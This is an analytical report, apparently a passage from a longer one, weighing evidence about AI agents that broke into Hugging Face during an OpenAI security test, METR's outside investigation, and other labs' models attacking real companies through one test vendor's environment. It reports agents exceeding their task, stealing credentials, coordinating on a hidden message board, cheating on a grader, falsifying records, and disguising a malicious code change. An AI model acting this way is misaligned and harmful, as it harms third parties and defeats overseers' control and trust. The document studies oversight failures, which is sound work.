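Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's explanation of its method. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside computer while stopping the intrusion, and later matched them with logs from its own platform.

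OpenAI acknowledged contributing to this timeline, and it published its own report a month later. Where the two documents agree, one company may therefore have relied on the other. The underlying log is better evidence, because Hugging Face had already described the log's more than 17,000 events on July 16.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes many of Hugging Face's figures, which can be set beside OpenAI's. All times are UTC.

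| Matter | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the outside computing environment | From 04:01 on July 9 | First confirmed at 11:34 on July 9 |
| Time inside Hugging Face | About two and a half days | July 11 to 13 |
| Machines affected | Eleven nodes | 41 production workers, with full control of at least one node |
| Key to the internal network | Used at 21:23 on July 11 | Taken at 20:18 on July 11 |
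| Administrator access to several clusters | 22:43 on July 11 | Around midnight that night |
| Data taken or read | Five customer datasets, apparently related to the tests | Private test files, rows from private datasets, and four private code repositories |
| Changes to source code | No unauthorized commits or branches found | Changed a private repository and proposed an edit, then withdrew it |

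The agreement on the network key is helpful because the entries describe different events. OpenAI recorded when the key was stolen, and Hugging Face recorded its use 65 minutes later, as one would expect if both timelines were accurate.

The figures of 41 workers and eleven nodes probably differ because they count different things. A worker is a running copy of a program, and one node, or machine, can host several. Neither figure confirms the other. OpenAI learned which workers the agents had reached partly from messages the workers sent back to the agents. Only Hugging Face's records could show whether OpenAI missed a worker whose message never arrived.

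The gap of seven and a half hours on July 9 is harder to explain. OpenAI's list of events shows that agents shared instructions for taking over the outside environment at 03:32, half an hour before Hugging Face's time. OpenAI may have listed only the first takeover it could confirm, in which case Hugging Face's earlier time is probably more accurate. The discrepancy also suggests that OpenAI did not simply copy Hugging Face's timeline.

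The two companies' accounts of the source code seem to conflict. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorized commits (saved changes) or branches (working copies), although it confirmed that the agents could write to its code. OpenAI wrote that an agent had changed a private repository and opened a draft request to include the change, which triggered an automatic test. The request was then closed and its branch deleted, so Hugging Face may have been describing what was left. Both companies agree that the altered code never reached Hugging Face's published software.

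Hugging Face also seems to have become less certain about the five datasets. An early copy of its timeline, which skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, described their contents as solutions to two security tests. The version that Schneier quoted on August 3 made the weaker but more defensible claim that the names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests.

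Some claims depend on Hugging Face alone. OpenAI could see what its agents received, but only Hugging Face could compare its published software with the originals or use its network records to rule out mass copying of an internal database. Hugging Face's reconstruction may also have gaps. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and the company used an AI model to decode most of it. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

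### CrowdStrike's validation

OpenAI wrote on July 29 that CrowdStrike, a large security firm, was helping to "validate our understanding" of what the models had done in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face. In the August report, OpenAI said it had engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate "key findings." It also listed CrowdStrike among the experts assisting its outside lawyers.

CrowdStrike investigates intrusions professionally, so it could have caught a misread log or an event in the wrong order, and its reputation would suffer if it endorsed a false account. But OpenAI does not say which findings CrowdStrike checked, what records it saw, or whether it disagreed with anything. If CrowdStrike worked mainly from OpenAI's logs, any records missing from them would have misled both companies.

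Readers also know the result only through OpenAI, the client. If CrowdStrike had disputed a finding, OpenAI could have corrected it, which would have improved the report, or kept it and not counted it as "key." Either way, OpenAI could still have written that CrowdStrike had validated its work. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers so that legal privilege may protect the results, which makes the public less likely to see them.

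Suppose OpenAI would announce a validation 95% of the time if its main findings were right, and 50% of the time if one of them was seriously wrong. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of 1.9, so the announcement should raise a reader's confidence in the findings from 80% to 88%. A statement by CrowdStrike listing the findings it had checked and the records it had used would deserve more weight.

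### What only OpenAI could know

Hugging Face's logs showed which commands had reached its systems, but only OpenAI could identify the models that had produced them. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that it said was mainly responsible. On July 21 it called the unreleased model "pre-release," which suggested that it planned to release the model to customers. A week later it said the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Nobody outside the company could easily check either description.

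The two companies' agreement about the agents' motive added little confirmation, because Hugging Face was writing after OpenAI's announcement and logs of commands are poor evidence of motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, the same explanation OpenAI had given on July 21.

On August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a more complicated explanation. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but mistakenly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained them, and many went on attacking Hugging Face for that reason. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise found that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still emphasized the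 search for solutions. All these explanations rely on the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

Most of the earlier warnings are public because OpenAI disclosed them. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other on the Artifactory server and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. When the server failed in early July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. The leaders handling that incident did not understand why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7, four days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

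OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Admitting this was against the company's interest, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had already sent it a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. The failures OpenAI described are therefore easy to believe, but it may have left out others.

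凤凰网's *再添新线索* (2026) ("New clues") reported a further finding by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts on May 13 and used them to send malformed files to the company's servers. In August, OpenAI had described an agent using one exposed Hugging Face token on May 13 to look for a file. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and told Hugging Face privately about the related activity. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers found a link to the July intrusion.

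On September 25 a group of researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which draws on traces the agents had left in public. It describes agents searching Hugging Face's Slack, an office messaging service, for information about their test. OpenAI had already reported that agents obtained access to Hugging Face's messaging platform, so the public traces corroborate that detail and add what the agents did there. The group released its evidence as a dataset, so other researchers can check its conclusions without permission from either company.

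## An outside investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI kept control of the agents' written reasoning, but in the summer of 2026 it let three outside researchers read much of it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three researchers published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

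METR and Redwood count as a single source because Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, and the three researchers studied the same records and wrote one report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave that report's length as 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, and credited it to "two independent research firms," which a reader could mistake for two confirmations.

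### What OpenAI agreed to

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. The planned two days of work on OpenAI's premises grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the server that the agents had turned into a message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at some length. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the records.

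The team could not search OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. It also could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to that model either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had written, but they could not rerun the same model in the same situation with one detail changed, as Wang and colleagues did with current models for the Replit deletion.

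The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behavior?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed for such investigations on July 28, the day before the agreement. In that proposal, summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. OpenAI requested the seventh question. Its answer could shift some blame to the designers of the test, but it was worth asking because the designers of ExploitGym, the test the agents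 were taking, estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

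Checking OpenAI's report was also out of scope, and the investigators did not see it before publication. Because both were published on the same day, their work is easy to mistake for a review of that report. After US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, the company referred him to METR and Redwood's assessment, among other documents. His office called the response "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs.

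OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' text. METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms of the work. It stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions "except where explicitly noted." One such note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

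### What the investigators found

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board at the time and had been there for at least four hours, over 90% joined quickly.

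The agents generally recognized that the attack was outside their task, and many recognized it was unethical. They joined because they expected the results to help the whole group cheat and because they tended to help their "peers." One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

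These findings changed the public's understanding of the incident, because Hugging Face could not tell from its logs that hundreds of agents had divided up the work or what they had told each other about it.

METR's account of the motive is harder to count as confirmation. Like OpenAI's blog post, it concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. But OpenAI had been reading METR's drafts since August 1, and METR wrote that its investigation had partly informed OpenAI's report. METR had also interviewed OpenAI's researchers, so the two did not reach this conclusion independently. More reassuringly, OpenAI's technical report placed the emphasis elsewhere, so OpenAI evidently did not make the investigators match its text.

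### How the conclusions changed between visits

| Visit | Evidence | Findings afterward |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with time to decode files and trace messages to the agents that wrote them | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but uncertainty about how well they coordinated |
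| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search, some of which the team already had | A detailed account of the agents' joint projects and of who led them |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To find out how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

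A report based on that selection would have described the incident from less than a third of the evidence. It might still have been accurate, but neither METR nor its readers could have known whether it was. METR had asked for broader data on August 3 and said it would go ahead without the data if it could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead because collecting the data would take time. OpenAI invited the team back on August 12, after the sampling had shown how large the gap was.

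METR repeated the test with the larger set. Of 100 random messages, it traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a particular agent, but could not trace the last one. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. The result supports METR's estimate that agents in the set produced more than 95% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts were incomplete, so METR estimated that it could read a little over 90% of the activity.

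The team had also thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage in a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. On the same visit, they found that agents had falsified some of the records in about 7% of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

### Whose evidence the findings rest on

Random sampling protects against a selection that omits most of what happened, but both datasets in the test came from OpenAI. To hide an agent completely, somebody would have had to remove its transcript, its messages and other agents' replies to it, which would be hard to do without leaving traces. This reasoning doesn't cover activity that never involved the message board, because the final search selected only agents that had used the board.

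The copy of the board may be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after its agents had gained enough control over the surrounding systems to delete or change messages. The investigators saw no successful deletion in their transcripts, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

| Claim | What METR relied on |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI model's search of the transcripts |
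| The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13 | OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face's timeline, and the transcripts |
| OpenAI gave the team unedited transcripts | OpenAI's statement; the team noticed no sign of editing |
| OpenAI never intended to release the main model | OpenAI's statement |
| Agents first gained administrator access to the Artifactory server on June 26 | OpenAI's statement; checking it was out of scope |

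The end date has the best support, because Hugging Face knew from its own systems when it had cut the agents off. OpenAI chose June 26 as the start of the period under investigation, and the investigators could not test its reason for that limit without looking at earlier events. METR did not examine the agents' use of message boards during training, which dated back to May, or their continued attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. Nearly everything it read dated from July 7 to July 13.

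### An AI model as the investigators' assistant

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments models process), so the three researchers could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its instances wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers checked what they could by hand.

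Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One instance of the reviewing model left out a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another instance to look again, it suggested that the first review might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change.

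Errors of this kind are worse than random ones because a larger sample doesn't help. If the model excuses the same behavior every time, reading more transcripts repeats the mistake. METR said it could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, though it found no specific case. METR's findings about how rarely agents tried to deceive humans are the most vulnerable to this problem, because they depend on the model recognizing deception. The number of messages on the board is much more reliable, since a simple text search can count them.

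A second analysis by another developer's model would have been a useful check, but it would have required OpenAI to share confidential transcripts with a competitor or let the team run an openly available model on OpenAI's premises. METR argued that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. That is plainly true, but more time or more people would have reduced its dependence on the model.

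### Was it independent?

Critics objected to the limited period, the small team and OpenAI's power over the text. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times among other sources, wrote that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit of the incident." It also suggested that the agents' operation had been broader than OpenAI acknowledged. The limits are not in doubt, since METR had published them. Some critics refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite METR the next time.

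METR addressed that problem in a footnote, writing that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It said this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI's feedback had also led to changes in emphasis and tone. The admission is believable because it hurts METR's own standing. It suggests that the report's counts and quoted reasoning deserve more confidence than its balance of praise and criticism.

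The investigators reply to their critics that early access was worth accepting OpenAI's terms. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, showed them unredacted reasoning, and twice gave them more data when they said they were missing some. METR called this "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation." METR has an interest in saying so, because it hopes to do more such work. But without the invitation, the public would have had only OpenAI's description of what its agents were thinking. The investigation set a good precedent for access but a poor one for who controls the questions, and later companies could copy either part.

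The investigators had their own leanings. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot." People who study the danger of uncontrolled AI may be quicker to find it than a company that sells AI. That leaning makes METR more useful as a second observer, because a wish to reassure the public cannot explain why it agreed with OpenAI about what the agents did.

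### Comparison with air accident investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates airline accidents. Its staff have a legal right to inspect wreckage and company records, and the airline must preserve both until they arrive. METR had no such right. OpenAI often granted METR's requests, but OpenAI decided which data to collect and when to hand them over.

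If an airline refuses to provide documents or testimony, the NTSB can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce them, and ask a court to enforce it. METR could only withdraw or describe what was missing. Describing it was fairly effective here because OpenAI did not want a report that said most of the evidence was absent. A company with more to hide might have preferred such a report to a complete one.

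The greatest difference is editorial control. Airlines and manufacturers supply engineers to help the NTSB establish the facts, and they can propose conclusions, but the agency's staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause. The law protects trade secrets, but a manufacturer cannot strike passages from the report. The NTSB also publishes a file of factual evidence for each major investigation, so other engineers can check its reasoning. OpenAI released no comparable set of transcripts.

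Air investigators still depend on the companies involved, because nobody else understands a new aircraft's systems as well, and critics have long complained about the influence this gives manufacturers. METR's reliance on OpenAI's staff to explain the data was therefore normal, but aviation investigators do not let the manufacturer choose the questions.

Aviation companies also get some legal protection in return, because US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. METR could not offer OpenAI this protection, and several states were already making legal demands, so OpenAI had good reason to keep the investigation narrow. However, the NTSB's major investigations usually take a year or more, while METR published four weeks after reaching its agreement.

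### One reviewer for several organizations

Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, that it had also signed an agreement with METR, covering break-ins by its Claude models during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had announced a METR review of an incident in its own testing.

Neither review appears to have come out by late November. METR's list of publications on November 23 includes neither, but it also omits the Hugging Face report, so the list is not conclusive. Anthropic had by then assessed both sets of incidents itself. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that the model's conduct in the British test was severe. Until METR publishes, its announced involvement is not evidence that either organization's account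 is correct.

The agreement with Anthropic had already been useful, though. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, and a scan of that set revealed a fourth break-in. An outside review can improve a company's account before the reviewer has read anything, because the company has to assemble a complete record.

METR published other work on Anthropic in the autumn, under varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expected different terms in future. Two reviews published on November 5 had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether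 its findings depended on the missing material.

Those rights mattered immediately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them, so they had to trust METR on points they could otherwise have checked. They had some reason to do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. A reviewer's agreement is more informative when it also publishes its disagreements with the company, because readers know it would not have endorsed every claim.

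Reviewing several companies helps METR notice patterns across them. Its Hugging Face report mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, and it has spent three weeks testing the internal monitoring of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A new investigator at each company would miss such patterns or take longer to find them.

But METR's reviews of different companies can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each reviewer's search method has a 20% chance of being unable to detect some kind of deception. If three companies each hired a different reviewer, and the reviewers' methods failed independently, the chance that all three would miss it is 0.8%. If one reviewer used the same method at all three companies, the chance would be 20%, and the three clean reports would look like broad agreement across the industry.

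Money is probably not METR's main constraint, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate incidents. Experienced staff and access are harder to get. METR also holds confidential material from competing companies, which makes it a target. In 2026 it disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it is the only source for that claim.

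## Four laboratories and one testing vendor

The break-ins that Anthropic asked METR to investigate were part of a larger group. Between July 30 and September 18, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests. All four had hired Irregular, a startup that builds simulated computer networks for AI models to attack. Irregular said that all four disclosures concerned one issue in its test environment. Because the disclosures share a single source on some points, they do not independently confirm those points.

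### What each company disclosed

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, starting on July 23. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reported three incidents, spread over six of the 141,006 runs searched (a run is one attempt by a model at a test). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access.

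In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

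Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. It was still trying to contact the third. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the next day that none of the targeted companies had discovered the break-ins earlier, which extended the claim to the third organization.

OpenAI (2026) followed on August 4, reporting one case from Irregular's tests in which a model exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta issued a short statement a day later. Google was the last to disclose, on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had first reported the story. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real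 companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped when it realized the companies were real, that the companies suffered no damage, and that it did not consider this misalignment.

Two details about the Meta incident have weaker support than the rest. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) repeated both details but attributed them to The Information, so it does not independently confirm them. In the statement Reuters quoted, Meta confirmed neither detail and said only that a model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service."

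### Anthropic's second search

Anthropic found the fourth break-in after gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for its July search, which missed this incident. The discovery brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but the reviewer was again an AI model. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor would have missed the PyPI attack because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

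Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," because Claude appeared to believe that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In September it reran Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

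This correction went against Anthropic's interest and is good evidence that the July explanation was too favorable to the model. It also weakens the similar explanation that Google gave in a press statement, without any comparable experiments.

### Who told whom

| Company | Its account of the notifications | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It told Irregular and the affected organizations it could reach | July 27 |
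| OpenAI | Irregular told OpenAI | July 29 |
| Irregular | All "relevant labs were notified"; it does not say by whom | Late July |
| Google | It "ensured the three entities were made aware" | No date |
| Meta | Nothing in its public statement | No date |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts are consistent. Anthropic found the problem and told Irregular, which alerted OpenAI two days later. Irregular says that it acted after working on the issue with one of its customers, which supports this order.

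Irregular's statement to Sabin did not say who had notified whom, and at least one journalist reported it incorrectly. Constantin (2026), *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, stated in its headline that Irregular had told four laboratories about their models' break-ins, but Anthropic had told Irregular about its own. The article also dated all the incidents to May, when Google's occurred, although Anthropic had described incidents from January and April.

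How each laboratory learned of its incidents matters for judging independence. Anthropic found its incidents by reading its own records. OpenAI learned of its case from the vendor, so its inquiry began with the vendor's description of what had gone wrong. The same is probably true of Meta and Google.

### How many incidents?

| What is counted | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
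| Laboratories | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Incidents, as each company described them | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Test runs | 7 | Not stated | Not stated | 3 | At least 12 |
| Organizations entered | At least 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Between 3 and 9, possibly more |
| Root causes, according to Irregular | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | 1 |

The number of affected organizations is the hardest to establish, because none of the companies has named the victims. The disclosures add up to at least nine. But Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same real domain, so the website that OpenAI's model exploited may well belong to the company that Opus 4.7 entered. If Meta's case and one of Google's also involved that company, the count drops from nine to six. The minimum is three, since Anthropic and Google each reported three separate organizations.

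The number of known incidents from Irregular's tests also grew, from three on July 30 to five on August 5 and nine on September 18. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called Meta's case the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company. The count seems to include OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three incidents (counted as one) and Meta's case, but not the case OpenAI had disclosed the day before.

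Public databases also differ in how they count these incidents. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) is a single entry covering OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The AI Incident Database gives Opus 4.7's attack and the PyPI attack separate entries, with 16 reports each. Both choices are defensible. Anyone measuring harm should count the organizations whose systems were accessed. To measure how often laboratories fail to contain their models, researchers should count causes instead, or a single vendor's mistake will look like an industry-wide trend.

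### What the disclosures corroborate

The laboratories' evidence is strongest on what their own models did, since each holds its own transcripts. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI attack so that others could study it. Four companies with separate records reported that their models attacked real systems after a test left them with internet access. Together, these reports support the general claim that models from several developers will sometimes do this. They don't corroborate each other's incidents, because Google, for example, has no records of what Claude did. No affected organization appears to have publicly confirmed any of these break-ins.

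Even on this point, OpenAI's account is not fully independent of Irregular's. OpenAI attributed part of it to "Irregular's investigation," including the finding that OpenAI's model had discovered and used credentials on the site. It also relied on Irregular for the statement that nothing beyond the site's own data was affected.

The evidence for the cause is much weaker. Transcripts can show that a model was online when its instructions said otherwise, but not why the connection was open. Establishing that would require Irregular's configuration records and its correspondence with each customer. OpenAI and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. Anthropic also wrote of a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner," which divides the blame more evenly. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for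 tests that typically had internet access. If that is right, the laboratories were partly responsible for a fault that two of them attributed to their vendor. All five companies also had reason to prefer blaming a misconfiguration to saying that nobody could control the models.

Finding the same fault at four laboratories was a reason to suspect a common cause. Suppose, to use an invented number, that any test environment has a 5% chance of a fault like this one. If the four laboratories used unrelated environments, the chance that all of them had the fault would be 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If they shared one environment, it would be 1 in 20, which is 8,000 times more likely. The true ratio is smaller, because laboratories copy each other's methods and separate environments could easily contain the same mistake.

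Constantin argued that the story was about managing suppliers rather than what models can do, because it involved one misconfigured environment and not four laboratories losing control of four models. This usefully corrects the early coverage but goes too far. Irregular itself wrote that models stayed inside the simulation in the "vast majority" of runs, so the open connection does not fully explain the attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already blamed both poor operational security and the model's own conduct. It asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment was sealed, and to tell models that they should not use the internet rather than that they couldn't.

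### Irregular's account

Martin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the company had declined to say whether other clients were affected. A spokesperson called the three known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue." About a week later, Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which referred to "a handful of cases" without giving a total. The only event it dated was Anthropic's disclosure on July 30.

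Irregular wrote that it had timed the post to follow comments from "all relevant customers," but Google did not disclose its incidents until about five weeks later. In September, Irregular's spokesperson confirmed that the Gemini incidents involved the same issues and that the relevant laboratories had known since late July. Either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer in August, or its statement was untrue. Later in the post, Irregular wrote more carefully that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. An attentive reader might have guessed that a customer had not yet disclosed, especially since ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had noted that Irregular listed Google as a customer.

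Irregular also traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario," in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. This conflicts with Anthropic's earlier statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and the PyPI attack had nothing to do with a company's name. The open internet connection may have been one fault, but the matching name was a separate fault that explains only some of the incidents.

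The companies' wording is also suspiciously similar. OpenAI wrote on August 4 that its case "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape or a zero-day," meaning that the model had not broken out of its test environment or used a previously unknown flaw. Three days later, Irregular's spokesperson stressed that the incidents involved neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action." Martin pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 had gone. Two companies might describe a simple attack in similar words by chance, but Irregular acknowledged "joint work with others on their disclosures." The agreement between the vendor and its customers on how minor the attacks were should therefore not count as two separate judgments.

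Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's account, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He objected most strongly to how Irregular counted incidents: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also complained that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the possibility of a new domain appearing after the test is designed. He argued that only one of these could be the actual cause, and that Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems, but Woodward thought this could mislead because the customers were the AI laboratories and the victims were other companies.

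Woodward's point about counting is right. His argument about the three explanations is a little too strict, because an engineer can carelessly overlook a domain partly because it is obscure. He also said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," but outsiders could test the claim about a single scenario against Anthropic's disclosure, and Google's announcement later contradicted the claim about timing. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether anybody had notified the affected third parties. Irregular's post now says twice that they were notified, so either The Record made a mistake or Irregular has since edited the post.

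Irregular has a reasonable defense. It held confidential information about competing customers, and naming Google before Google had spoken could have breached its obligations. Its audit was unfinished, and any total it gave in mid-August could have been too low, because Anthropic did not disclose the January incident until September. Irregular admitted, against its own interest, that the choice of name was a human oversight. It also explained that the attacks were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs full of the hacking the tests were meant to produce. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, about 1 in 23,500, are consistent with that rate, though not all of those runs took place in Irregular's environment.

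Irregular could have kept its customers' names confidential and still reported that at least four were affected and given the dates of the fault and its repair. The UK AI Security Institute, which disclosed an incident in its own tests that August, gave the number of events and the times it detected them.

### How readers treat repeated claims

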